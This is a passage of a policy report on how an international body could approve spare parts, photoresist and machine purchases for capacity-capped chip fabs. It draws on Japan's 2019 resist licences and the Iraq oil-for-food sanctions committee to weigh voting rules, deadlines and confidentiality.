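The calculation ties parts to the cap, since a fab with ten approved machines receives enough parts for ten. If it secretly installed an eleventh or kept a retired machine in working order, it would have to take parts from its approved machines. The allowance should fall when a machine leaves the site, but it should not rise automatically when the fab runs its machines harder.

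Even a correct allowance can leave a surplus. If better maintenance made the modules last 7,000 hours, the fab would need only ten a year. It could still order all 14 and put aside 20 in five years, a two-year supply. A return rule would prevent this. After the first two spares, the toolmaker would send a new module only in exchange for a worn one, so the fab's stock would stay at two however many it used. Toolmakers already take back and refurbish many expensive parts, so the rule wouldn't be a great burden. It would also let the body set the allowance generously, because an overestimate would no longer add to the stock.

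Returns won't work for parts that break into pieces or for chemicals that the machine uses up. Instead, the fab could let an inspector see the broken part, or the toolmaker could confirm the replacement from the machine's own records. Toolmakers often stop making a module and replace it with a better one. The body should accept the new version as a repair if the machine's rated speed stays the same. If the new module could run faster, the toolmaker could limit it in software, although the fab might later find a way to remove the limit.

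### A breakdown on a Saturday night

Suppose the laser in one of the ten scanners fails late on a Saturday. The fab has already used both its spare modules that month, and the nearest one is in a warehouse abroad. On the earlier assumptions of 230 wafers an hour and 20 exposures per wafer, each day without the machine costs the fab:

230 × 24 × 0.8 ÷ 20 ≈ 220 wafers

The fab would lose about 440 wafers during a two-day delivery and about 11,000 during a 50-day review. The press estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer sells for around $20,000, so the longer wait would lose the fab about $220 million in sales, nearly the price of a new EUV machine. These figures assume that EUV is the fab's bottleneck. If other scanners had spare capacity, they could make up some of the loss.

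A standing approval lets the toolmaker ship a replacement module at any hour without waiting for an official. Its engineers diagnose the fault remotely and confirm that the scanner's serial number is on the approved list. If the year's allowance still covers another module, the warehouse ships it that night. The toolmaker records the shipment, and the fab sends back the failed module.

The scheme needs an emergency rule for a fab that has used its whole allowance. The toolmaker could ship one module immediately and notify the approving body within two working days, attaching the machine's fault record. The body would review the case afterwards and could deduct the module from the next year's allowance. A limit of, say, two such shipments per quarter would keep the exception small. Beyond that limit, the fab would need approval before shipment, and the body would have to answer within a day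 or two.

A fab that faked a breakdown to get an extra module would gain very little, because it would have to return a failed module whose condition the toolmaker could check, and the scanner's records would show whether it had really stopped. The greater danger is that the toolmaker helps the fab cheat. It earns money from each part and wants to please its customer, so it may accept a doubtful fault report or describe a faster module as an ordinary replacement. The approving body could make the toolmaker's standing approval depend on honest records. If the toolmaker lied, all its shipments to capped fabs would need individual permission.

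National export licensing could still defeat the arrangement. If the module contains controlled American technology and the warehouse is in the Netherlands, the American and Dutch governments may both have to approve its export. The agreement would have to oblige supplier countries to issue matching licences in advance, covering the same sites, machines and emergency shipments. Otherwise the toolmaker could have the international body's permission and still wait weeks for an export licence.

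## Approving photoresist and other materials

A fab may keep a scanner for decades, but it uses up its photoresist within weeks or months. Because every exposure needs a fresh coat and resist spoils in storage, the fab depends on steady deliveries. A government that can refuse those deliveries can stop a fab that is already running. Because resist use is steady, it may also be possible to estimate how many wafers a capped fab processes from how much resist it buys.

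### Why so few firms make EUV resist

Most photoresist is a mixture of a polymer, a compound that releases acid under light, a solvent and some additives. The acid changes how easily the polymer dissolves, so the fab can wash away the exposed areas and keep the rest as a pattern. As Murashige (2023) explains in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, makers have to balance how fine a pattern the resist can hold, how smooth the pattern's edges are and how little light the resist needs. Improving one usually makes another worse.

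A scanner runs faster with a resist that needs less light, so a new resist could have the same effect as a machine upgrade. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* describes a tin-based resist that JSR planned to mass-produce in South Korea from 2026. According to JSR's subsidiary Inpria, the resist absorbs EUV light about five times as efficiently as conventional resist. An approving body couldn't judge the gain from a recipe, so it should recalculate the fab's capacity after each change of resist.

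Each photoresist recipe has to suit a particular fab's process, and sometimes a single layer of a single chip. A new process generation takes hundreds of rounds of testing between supplier and fab. Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), a Chinese article on Japan's position in the market, attributes Japan's lead to decades of this work, which left Japanese firms with thousands of recipes already proven in production. It also cites an estimate of about $3.3 billion for the world chip resist market in 2025, less than a tenth of ASML's sales. A newcomer would have to spend heavily for a share of a small market, which helps keep EUV resist in the hands of JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK).

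The Japanese state also has a direct stake in the business. A government-backed fund bought JSR in 2024. In November 2026 Mitsui Chemicals said that it and the state-owned Development Bank of Japan would buy the company for about $11.6 billion, including debt, according to Law360's *Mitsui Joins Bank To Buy Chip Materials Maker For $11.6B*.

However, Japanese firms don't make all their resist in Japan. TOK and Shin-Etsu have plants in Taiwan, and JSR expects to open one there as early as 2028. TOK also finished a new materials plant in South Korea in September, as Cheng (2026) reports in *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*. Resist shipped from a Taiwanese plant to a Taiwanese fab doesn't cross a border, so a Japanese export licence doesn't cover it. A chip agreement would have to require the resist maker to seek approval, wherever its plant is.

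### How soon a fab would run out

High-end resist reportedly keeps for only three to six months, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). Suppliers publish slightly longer figures for ordinary grades. MicroChemicals, a German supplier, lists six to nine months for several resists but guarantees only three months of remaining life on delivery. In its *Shelf Life Policy*, Kayaku Advanced Materials promises at least six months from shipment for one product line.

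These expiry dates are guarantees of quality, and resist doesn't become useless as soon as they pass. Kayaku's policy allows extensions on some products. A government that had left the agreement might use old resist and accept more defects, so the approving body shouldn't assume that a stockpile is harmless after six months.

Large chipmakers hold several weeks to a few months of key materials, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage* (2026), but replacing a lost supplier takes much longer. The article describes how the war in Iran cut Japan's supply of naphtha, the raw material for two solvents used in resist. Japanese resist makers could buy the solvents from South Korea or China instead, but Samsung and SK Hynix would then have to requalify the resist, which usually takes about a year, and longer for the newest processes. Switching to a different company's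 resist would presumably take at least as long, unless the fab had already qualified it.

Even an existing supplier can't respond quickly. JSR's delivery time for photoresist had risen from about three months to four by December 2026, according to Eastmoney's *日本JSR光刻胶交货周期据悉从约三个月延长至四个月* (2026).

A complete refusal by the Japanese firms would therefore stop most leading-edge production within one to six months, and the fab would need a year or more to recover. This is faster than refusing a new machine, which has no effect on current output, but it still leaves time for a breakout. The ten-scanner fab in the earlier example processes 67,000 wafers a month, so with six months of resist it could process about 400,000 more. If all of them carried AI processors, they would yield about 24 million chips, including defective ones.

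A two-month limit on stocks would cut this to about 8 million. It would also leave the fab more exposed to an earthquake or a solvent shortage, though a fab with several suppliers could handle that risk better than one with a single supplier. A limit of two to three months seems reasonable, provided that deliveries don't need a new decision each time.

### Japan's licences for South Korea, 2019 to 2023

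The closest real trial of approving materials shipment by shipment began on 4 July 2019, when Japan started to require an individual licence for each export to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a film used in displays). Before then, one bulk licence could cover up to three years of exports, according to EY (2019). Exporters now also had to apply to the trade ministry's head office, and the rule covered related technology as well (Baker McKenzie, 2019).

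The measure was narrower than many accounts suggest. The *Opinion on the Republic of Korea’s Draft* by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises on export controls, stresses that the measure covered only grades on Japan's control list. For photoresist, these were mainly EUV grades, which Samsung was only starting to use in volume. Resists for older processes, including those used for most memory chips at the time, were largely unaffected.

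Japan's trade ministry said in a statement quoted by BSS that "relations of trust" with South Korea had broken down, and it also cited problems with South Korea's export controls. South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Both explanations could be true, which is a problem for any approval system because an outsider can't easily tell a careful review from a punitive delay.

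A review could take up to 90 days. The first approvals came as follows:

| Material | First approval in 2019 | Time since 4 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photoresist | 8 August | 5 weeks |
| Hydrogen fluoride gas | Late August | 8 weeks |
| Fluorinated polyimide | By September | About 2 to 3 months |
| Liquid hydrogen fluoride | November | About 4 months |

Japan's trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, announced the first permit himself. The government normally kept such decisions private, but Seko said it had made an exception because South Korea was wrongly calling the measure an export ban (China Daily, *Japan allows 1st export of chemical to S Korea*, 2019). Samsung had applied for the hydrogen fluoride around the day the rule took effect, according to The Japan Times (2019). The South Korean broadcast *일본, 액체 불화수소도 수출 허가…3개 규제 품목 모두 '통과'* names Stella Chemifa as the exporter of the liquid form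 but doesn't give its application date, so the review may have taken less than four months.

There is no good evidence that Samsung or SK Hynix had to stop a production line. yam News' *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary, claims that the South Korean firms used up their stocks within three months. That is hard to reconcile with Japan having allowed some shipments of all three materials by then. Samsung could also buy EUV resist from Belgium, where JSR had a joint venture that was not subject to the Japanese licence. The episode therefore shows the effects of delay and uncertainty, but not those of a sustained refusal.

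The effect on trade was greatest for hydrogen fluoride. South Korean imports of it from Japan fell by roughly four-fifths between 2018 and 2021 as local producers such as Soulbrain expanded. South Korea still bought most of its resist from Japan, probably because hydrogen fluoride is a single compound that a rival can purify, while a fab builds its process around a particular resist formulation.

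South Korea made progress on resist with a lot of public money. Huxiu reports that Dongjin Semichem and others now supply Samsung and other large fabs with resist for argon fluoride (ArF) light, which the most advanced DUV machines use. The country remains one or two generations behind Japan in EUV resist after seven years of effort, even though it has two of the world's largest chipmakers. But the threat to its supply created new producers, and each one makes a later refusal to supply resist less effective.

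In December 2019, after less than six months, Japan relaxed its rule for photoresist and again allowed three-year bulk licences, though not for the other two materials, as Shilov (2019) reported in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*.

South Korea had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in September 2019. It paused the case that November, revived it the next year and obtained a panel to hear it. The case ended after three and a half years without a ruling, because South Korea withdrew it when Japan lifted the remaining restrictions in March 2023. The outcome would have been uncertain anyway, because WTO rules contain an exception for security measures. A fab with two months of resist can't wait years for a trade ruling, so a chip agreement would need its own way to challenge a delay.

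### Confirmed measures and rumours since 2025

Relations between Japan and China worsened in late 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. China has imposed most of the confirmed restrictions on materials since then. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan where they would strengthen Japan's military, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It then opened an investigation into imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking (DW, 2026). In September it began requiring cash deposits of up to 99.2% on those imports, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*.

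Nobody has confirmed that Japan stopped selling resist to China. In December 2025, Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* linked Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical to a halt. According to Huxiu, none of the three makes finished resist, and Japan's chief cabinet secretary denied the story on 3 December.

A more detailed version in June 2026 alleged that TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped taking Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist, and that China's resist imports from Japan had fallen by 95% in the first quarter. Asia Times noted that neither the Japanese government nor the companies had confirmed a coordinated halt.

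Huxiu checked the claim against Chinese customs data, which show that China imported more than 8,900 tonnes of resist from Japan from January to May, with no sudden drop. This is good evidence against a general halt, but the data don't list ArF or EUV resist separately. yam News relays an unverified claim that Japan had lengthened its reviews of high-end resist from 30 to 90 days and that new ArF orders had almost stopped. Its figure for total imports is more than twice Huxiu's, so at least one of the two figures is suspect.

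Trade statistics probably can't settle the matter. The international customs heading that Murashige uses for resist covers photographic chemicals in general, and the most advanced grades are a tiny part of the total. A month's supply of EUV resist for the example fab would weigh less than a tonne, as calculated below.

Japan could still use resist as a threat. Analysts quoted in The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi’s Taiwan remarks* (2026) named chip equipment and chemicals as Japan's strongest responses to Chinese pressure. Withholding resist would be expensive for Japan, since China accounted for about 28% of world demand in 2024. Under a chip agreement, Japan would have the same power, even though it might not have a capped fab of its own. Its participation would be essential, and buyers would want a guarantee that it couldn't suspend deliveries over an unrelated dispute.

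### Estimating output from litres of resist

The calculation multiplies the wafers allowed by the coatings each one needs and the resist used per coating:

litres per month = wafers per month × coatings per wafer × millilitres per coating ÷ 1,000

The example fab's 67,000 wafers each need 20 EUV exposures and therefore at least 20 coatings. The volume per coating is less certain. To coat a wafer, a machine drops liquid resist onto the centre and spins it, which throws off the excess. Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005) found that 0.4 to 0.5 millilitres was enough for thin resists, and 0.9 to 1.0 for thicker ones. EUV layers are thin, so this example uses 0.5:

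67,000 × 20 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 670 litres a month

A real allowance would also have to cover test wafers, wafers that the fab strips and coats again, and resist lost when engineers flush the pipes. More importantly, the 670 litres would cover a different number of wafers if the process changed:

| Process | Wafers a month from 670 litres |
| --- | --- |
| 20 coatings of 0.5 ml | 67,000 |
| 20 coatings of 0.4 ml | 84,000 |
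| 18 coatings of 0.5 ml | 74,000 |
| 18 coatings of 0.4 ml | 93,000 |
| 20 coatings of 1 ml | 34,000 |
| Memory chip with 5 coatings of 0.5 ml | 268,000 |

Two modest savings in resist would let the fab process 39% more wafers without buying more, if it had the machines. An allowance that assumed too little resist per wafer would be just as bad, because it could halve the output of a compliant fab. The range of possible volumes is wide, since training slides by Peterson give about 5 millilitres for an older 200-millimetre wafer, ten times the volume used here, even though that wafer has less than half the area.

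A count of litres would not cover dry resist, which is deposited from vapour. Lam Research developed this method, and *Partnership Streamlines EUV Dry Resist Tech Chemical Supply Chain* (2022) describes the company's plan to obtain the ingredients from Entegris and Gelest. A fab that switched some layers to dry resist would buy less liquid resist while printing as many wafers, so the approving body would also have to track the ingredients, using a separate conversion for each.

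Changes in chip mix are an even bigger problem. If the example fab switched its phone-chip lines to AI processors, its resist orders would hardly change, because both kinds of chip need about the same resist per wafer.

Resist deliveries are therefore too unreliable to enforce a cap, but they could help check a fab's declarations. The body could use the fab's own records to establish its normal resist use per wafer, then investigate if deliveries differed by more than, say, 15% from the amount its declared output implied. A sharp rise in ArF resist deliveries would also be worth investigating, since a fab that replaced each EUV exposure with several DUV exposures would need far more of it.

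### Wafers, gases and mask blanks

Deliveries of blank silicon wafers would measure output better than deliveries of photoresist. Each wafer start uses exactly one blank, whatever the number of layers or the thickness of the resist, and only a few companies make the 300-millimetre wafers that leading-edge fabs use. Fabs also buy wafers for testing, so deliveries would exceed production by a margin that inspectors could check. But blank wafers keep much longer than resist, so a government could stockpile them. Older fabs buy them too, so it could also divert wafers from an uncapped plant.

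The two counts are more useful together, because dividing the litres of EUV resist by the number of wafers gives the average use per wafer. A fall in that average could mean that the fab had cut the number of EUV exposures per wafer to get more wafers from the same machines, or only that it had become less wasteful. An inspector would have to look at the process records to tell which.

Gases are a worse measure of output than either. Their use depends on the recipe for each layer, many ordinary fabs buy the same ones, and shortages can change orders independently of output. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes such strain on tungsten-based materials in 2026. Mask blanks, the unpatterned plates from which photomasks are made, don't measure volume at all, because one set of masks can print thousands of wafers. They would be more useful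 for detecting preparations to make a new chip.

Photoresist suits the same standing permission as expensive spare parts, with a monthly volume for each site and a limit on stocks. The permission should name the class of resist, such as EUV or ArF, but not its recipe. Suppliers could then improve a product without a new review, and wouldn't have to reveal its formula to governments whose firms compete with them. They would report each delivery to the approving body, which could question an unusual order while normal supplies continued. Reviewing each delivery for up to 90 days, as Japan's 2019 rule allowed, could stop a fab that held two months of stock, even if every delivery was approved.

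## Choosing who decides and how quickly

A single ministry decided Japan's 2019 photoresist reviews. An international body would give other governments, including the buyer's rivals, a say in such decisions. The length of a review would then depend on who could object and what happened when nobody replied. The Iran channel's rules on these points worked for a handful of cases a year, but a channel for chip fabs would have thousands.

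### How many cases would be open at once

The average backlog follows from two numbers:

open cases = applications per year × processing time in years

For the Iran channel, with about 5.4 proposals a year and 50 days for each:

5.4 × 50 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.7

On average, it had less than one case open. Suppose that capped fabs together placed 5,000 orders a year for machines, parts, service and materials. Nobody has counted the real number, so this figure is only an illustration. At the Iran channel's speed:

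5,000 × 50 ÷ 365 ≈ 685

Each government on the panel would also receive 20 new cases every working day. If it spent ten staff hours on each, it would need about 30 full-time reviewers, most of them reading harmless orders. A shorter deadline would reduce the number of open cases but not the work, because the reviewers would still have 5,000 decisions to make each year. Standing approvals would reduce the number of decisions. If they covered 4,750 of the orders, the reviewers would have 250 left to decide, for machines, upgrades and unusual requests, plus perhaps 100 renewals of standing approvals each year.

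| Procedure | Decisions a year | Days for each | Open cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of every order, at the Iran channel's speed | 5,000 | 50 | 685 |
| Review of every order, in two weeks | 5,000 | 14 | 192 |
| Standing approvals, at the Iran channel's speed | 350 | 50 | 48 |
| Standing approvals, in four weeks | 350 | 28 | 27 |

With standing approvals, each government makes one or two decisions per working day, which a small office could manage even at the Iran channel's pace.

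The formula assumes that reviewers keep up. If 20 cases arrive each working day and reviewers finish 19, the backlog grows by about 250 cases a year. A deadline only determines whether the unread cases are approved or rejected by default.

### Iraq's sanctions committee before and after 2002

The UN once reviewed civilian trade on about this scale. The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. From 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the money on civilian goods, with the UN holding the funds. A sanctions committee of the Council's 15 members reviewed the contracts. In 2002 the programme received 6,151 applications, 1,660 of them for oil equipment, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003).

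Originally, a contract for food or medicine went through if no committee member objected within two days, and other goods had a seven-day window, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of an inquiry led by the former American central banker Paul Volcker. But any member could put a contract on hold indefinitely. The United States was responsible for about 90% of holds, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. One doubtful item held up everything else in its contract. In one case, water trucks worth $34 million were on hold pending more technical specifications from the supplier.

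By late June 2002, 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion were on hold. The backlog formula gives a rough estimate of their wait. Members placed 1,115 new holds in 2002. If these were spread evenly over the year, the June backlog equaled two years of new holds, and if they all came in the first half, it equaled one year. The average hold therefore probably lasted at least a year, although the written rules allowed a week.

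In May 2002 the Council's resolution 1409 reversed the starting point. Until then Iraq could import only what the Council permitted. Now it could import any civilian goods except items on a Goods Review List, which MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* says ran to 332 pages. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq, Extends ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002) reproduces the new procedure:

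1. A UN office registered the application within 10 working days.
2. Experts from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, had 10 working days to compare the goods with the list. If they found nothing listed, the sale went ahead without any government voting on it.
3. If they found a listed item, the sanctions committee had 10 working days to approve it, attach conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. The rest of the contract could proceed.

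If the experts or the committee missed a deadline, the application counted as approved. An unlisted item therefore took at most 20 working days and a listed one about 30, not counting time spent on appeals and questions to the supplier. After four months, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002) found that actual times were well within these limits.

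| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Forbidden unless permitted | Permitted unless listed |
| Who could stop an unlisted civilian item | Any of 15 governments | No government acting alone |
| Time limit | 2 or 7 days, but none on holds | 10 working days at each stage |
| Old contracts still waiting | 2,202, worth over $5.4 billion (June 2002) | 753, worth almost $2.6 billion (December 2002) |

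The experts found listed items in only 4.2% of the applications they reviewed. They also re-examined 1,860 of the contracts on hold, after the UN office had returned the most suspect ones to the suppliers. They cleared 969 and found listed items in 119. For most of the others, suppliers still hadn't answered questions by the end of the year. The experts couldn't judge a pump without its specifications, and the United Nations' *Minimizing Delays in Contract Approval* warned suppliers that an assessment would stall without enough technical detail.

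After the reform, the committee still turned down 53 of the first 74 applications with listed items that it finished reviewing. The list mainly meant that governments spent their time on the cases they disagreed about.

In the same year, the same committee also handled applications for goods bought outside the oil-for-food programme, under a separate procedure without expert review. It blocked 4,218 of 8,898, or 47%, and put another 831 on hold. The Secretary-General reported that leaving the technical judgement to governments appeared to have caused many unnecessary blocks and holds. The comparison is imperfect, because the UN didn't control the money in those sales and members may have objected for that reason. But a difference this large suggests that expert review against a published list prevented many refusals.

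The committee also approved a fast-track list of 5,888 items, mostly for health and food, and rejected only 103 of the items proposed. The UN office could clear listed items without sending them to the experts. This was a standing approval by type of goods. For fabs, a standing approval by site would be safer, because the danger depends on how many parts a fab receives.

The list was hard to negotiate. According to GAO, the United States and Russia did most of the bargaining over its most contentious part, which covered computers, telecommunications and similar goods. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454 (2002)* ordered one review of the list after 90 days and another before 180 days had passed. A chip equipment list would need similar dates for revision to avoid a long delay like the one in updating the Iran channel's lists.

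The new procedure ran for less than a year before the 2003 war, so it shows that experts can clear a large backlog quickly but not how well they would do over a decade.

### Who may apply

In both the Iran and Iraq cases, the exporting state or a UN agency had to submit the application. Under the same rule, the Dutch government would apply for approval of each ASML scanner, and the Japanese government would apply on behalf of each resist supplier.

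The best argument for this rule is that a government endorses the sale and can complete its national licence check at the same time, without duplicating work. American agencies reviewed Iraq contracts for the UN committee and then used the same work for US export licences. GAO found that the United States refused only four of the 503 licence applications in 2000 and 2001 that met UN requirements.

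The argument against having governments file the applications is that a government could block a sale by never filing. It would not have to give a reason, and the buyer would have no decision to challenge. Washington has left a request from SK Hynix's Dalian plant unanswered, which shows how useful such silence can be in a separate negotiation.

Dealing with states was practical for the UN because it could not have known every seller. The oil-for-food programme bought from about 5,700 companies. Chip supply is much more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. An approving body could easily deal directly with so few firms.

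The fab should apply for its own standing approval, since only the fab knows everything it buys. For a new machine, the toolmaker should file with the approving body and its own government on the same day. The government could still refuse an export licence, but it would have to do so openly and by a deadline.

### Who votes, and whether the capped state does

The Iran deal gave every participating government a vote, whereas the MIRI draft's Executive Council would start with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond faster if few parties must consent to changes. The Council could add members later and invite other parties to join its discussions as non-voting participants.

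The Netherlands and Japan control much of what a fab needs, so although two members can decide faster than six, these countries could withhold export licences even without seats. They would in effect have vetoes outside the procedure, with no deadline or duty to explain. Giving them seats would bring those vetoes under the rules. South Korea has a similar claim to a seat because it is home to two of the main memory makers.

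Taiwan is the most difficult case. Its fabs would be among the most important under any cap, but China would oppose treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. This would solve the legal problem, but it would bind Taiwan to decisions it had no vote on. Taiwan's membership in the World Trade Organization, as a separate customs territory under the name Chinese Taipei, might be a model for giving it a seat.

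If approval required consensus, a capped state's vote would do little to get its own purchases approved, as in the Iran channel. But both members of the MIRI Council would have caps, so each could block the other's purchases. If China refused a scanner for a fab in Arizona, the United States could refuse one for a fab in Shanghai in return.

There is a good argument for letting capped states vote despite this risk. A government that can see the reasons for a refusal, and that judges other countries' purchases under the same rules, is more likely to accept the result. Iran stayed in its working group after five refusals. The drawback, as with Iran, is that other governments may hesitate to share intelligence in front of the buyer.

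The buyer's vote would count for much more under majority voting. If approval took four of six votes, a state voting on its own fab would need to persuade only three others. A reasonable compromise would let the state speak on its own cases but not vote on them.

### Consensus or majority

Consensus becomes more restrictive as the panel grows. Suppose each member objects to 2% of cases, independently of the others. The share of cases with at least one objection would be:

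1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of members

That gives 4% for a panel of two, 11% for six and 26% for fifteen. At 5,000 cases a year, a panel of six would refuse about 570. Real objections are not independent. In the Iraq case, the United States did most of the blocking, so a smaller committee that included it would have had nearly as many holds.

Article III of the MIRI draft requires consensus for every "proactive" decision of the Executive Council, so a proposal fails if the members cannot agree. Each member can also veto decisions by the technical body. Because Article VI requires the Council's consensus for transfers of AI chip manufacturing equipment, either member country could block any such transfer in the world. Article III sets no deadline for the Council to decide.

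A veto is defensible for new machines because a scanner can run for decades, which makes a mistaken approval hard to undo, whereas a refusal leaves the fab with the capacity it already had. A veto may also be necessary to get both Washington and Beijing to sign, since neither is likely to join an agreement that lets other countries approve its rival's expansion over its objection.

None of this applies to repairs, where a veto could shut down a scanner the fab already has. Any member of the Iraq committee could veto anything, and its founders may not have thought much about that rule. The committee adopted consensus at its second meeting, in August 1990. The Independent Inquiry Committee could not tell why from the minutes, and noted that the Security Council itself doesn't require consensus. The Iraq committee's chair had no real power to break a deadlock, and one former chair called the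 job "most miserable".

A more successful example is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies used from about 1950 to 1994 to restrict sales of advanced technology to communist countries. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and by the end it had 17 members. But the members were allies with a common adversary, and the buyers had no seat. Even among allies, unanimity was workable partly because CoCom didn't put every sale to the whole group. For less sensitive items, a government could issue the licence itself and tell the others afterwards.

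A fab channel could require consensus only for decisions that change the bargain, such as raising the cap or adding a fab. Because the governments have already agreed to the capacity allowed under an existing cap, the panel could approve a machine that fits under it unless a majority objected. The Iran deal also mixed its voting rules, since members could be outvoted on inspectors' access but not on imports.

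The strongest objection to majority voting is that the majority could ignore good intelligence held by one member. That member could be allowed to delay a purchase once, for perhaps 30 working days, and to demand an inspection of the fab during that time. If the United States and China still insisted on vetoes over machines, the agreement could give each of them a fixed number a year, say, five, so that they would have to save them for the orders that worried them most.

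The technical body could decide on requests for ordinary parts. The MIRI draft already gives it a similar role for finished AI chips. Under Article V, a party must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. In an emergency, the party can move the chips first and report afterwards.

### What silence should mean

In the Iran channel, silence counted as approval. If the same rule applied to 5,000 fab orders a year, many would be approved without being read. A government planning to expand a fab could exploit this by filing hundreds of harmless applications in the same week as the one for the expansion.

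The alternative, treating silence as refusal, has an equally serious weakness, because any member could stop a sale by doing nothing, without having to record or defend an objection. A government short of staff would block trade by accident.

The right choice depends on which mistake costs more. Let *p* be the share of unanswered cases that are dangerous, *L* the harm from approving a dangerous one and *C* the harm from refusing a harmless one. Silence should mean approval when:

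p × L < (1 − p) × C

If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, approval is the better default as long as fewer than about 9% of unanswered requests are dangerous. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the limit falls to about 1%. A spare module that the fab must exchange for a worn one can do little harm, while refusing it could stop a scanner, so approval is clearly the better default. For a large expansion, refusal is the safer default. Rival governments will disagree about how much more harm a wrong approval does, so they should set the defaults in the agreement rather than case by case.

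In Iraq's case, silence meant approval both before and after 2002, but under the old rules a member could escape the deadline by placing a hold. The 2002 reform put a time limit on almost everyone. If a supplier didn't answer a question within 90 days, its application was suspended, and it lapsed after another 90 days. Once the supplier answered, the committee had 20 working days to act, or the sale went ahead. But the procedure didn't limit how many times reviewers could ask for more information, so a fab channel should allow one round of questions per case, with a second only if the first answers raise a new concern.

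To prevent the flooding tactic, silence should count as approval only after technical staff have certified that the purchase keeps the fab within its cap. The rules would then be:

| Purchase | Who or what can stop it | If the governments don't answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts, service or materials within a standing approval | Technical staff, if the order exceeds the allowance | It goes ahead |
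| Machine or upgrade certified to fit under the cap | A majority of the panel | It goes ahead |
| New fab, higher cap or uncertified machine | Any member | It fails |

The middle row still needs a real review period. Buyers already wait a long time for a new scanner, so there is no reason to limit each government agency to a few days, as the Iran channel did. The agencies could also read the file at the same time instead of passing it from one to the next.

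### Restricting trade that is already lawful

Because the Iran channel opened trade that the UN had previously banned, even a slow approval left Iran better off than before. An Iranian factory that waited 50 days for a machine tool could not have bought it legally a year earlier. A capped fab, however, already buys scanners, parts and resist, subject to national export controls, so every delay would leave it worse off.

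The Iran channel received only one proposal in its first half-year, so officials had time to learn the job. A fab channel would face its full caseload on the first day. If its staff needed three months to get ready, 1,250 orders would be waiting at the illustrative rate. In Iraq, the UN needed about four months just to return the old holds or send them to the experts, and many of those cases then waited longer for answers. The agreement should therefore give every declared fab a temporary standing approval for its existing machines, starting the day the agreement takes effect. Orders already placed could go ahead if they fitted under the cap.

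The burden of proof should also differ. It was reasonable to ask a seller to show why an exception for Iran was safe, but when trade is lawful, a government that wants to stop a sale should have to explain how the sale would breach the cap. If orders are judged one at a time, a gradual build-up could escape this test because each order looks harmless. Keeping a running total of each fab's capacity would solve most of this problem, since the order that takes the fab over its limit would fail automatically.

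Restrictions on ordinary trade also lose support if they seem arbitrary. According to GAO, international support for the Iraq sanctions was eroding by 2001, and concern for Iraqi civilians led the Council to change them. Chipmakers would have far more political influence than Iraqi importers did. If a panel repeatedly stopped production lines over minor parts, the companies' home governments would soon want to leave the agreement.

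### Keeping orders secret from rival chipmakers

A fab's orders reveal a lot about how it works. The mix of etching and deposition tools suggests which process steps it has added, the timing shows when it expects to start volume production, and resist purchases give clues about the number of exposures. A panel that included the United States, South Korea and China would pass this information to governments whose companies compete with the fab. The Iran channel relied on a promise not to exploit commercial information, which was tolerable when the goods were machine tools for a car factory but would not be enough for TSMC.

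Refusing to disclose details would slow everything down, as the unanswered questions in Iraq showed. The usual proposal is therefore to divide the information. A technical secretariat would see the full order, while governments received a summary like this:

| Governments see | Only the secretariat sees |
| --- | --- |
| The fab's name and location | The layers and products the machines will make |
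| Two EUV scanners, 460 wafers an hour in total | Exposures per wafer and process settings |
| Capacity after the purchase: 2,760 wafers an hour, under a cap of 2,800 | Prices and delivery terms |
| Whether the secretariat found anything irregular | The documents behind its finding |

The summary still discloses the fab's lithography capacity, but nobody could enforce a cap while keeping that secret.

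Iraq is only a partial precedent for this arrangement. UN experts did the technical review, but committee members could request copies of applications within three days of approval, and some continued to look at every contract. A fab agreement would have to remove that right, and governments would object. GAO estimated that about 60 American officials examined proposed sales to Iraq, and a country that had built up a staff of that size would be reluctant to rely on someone else's summary.

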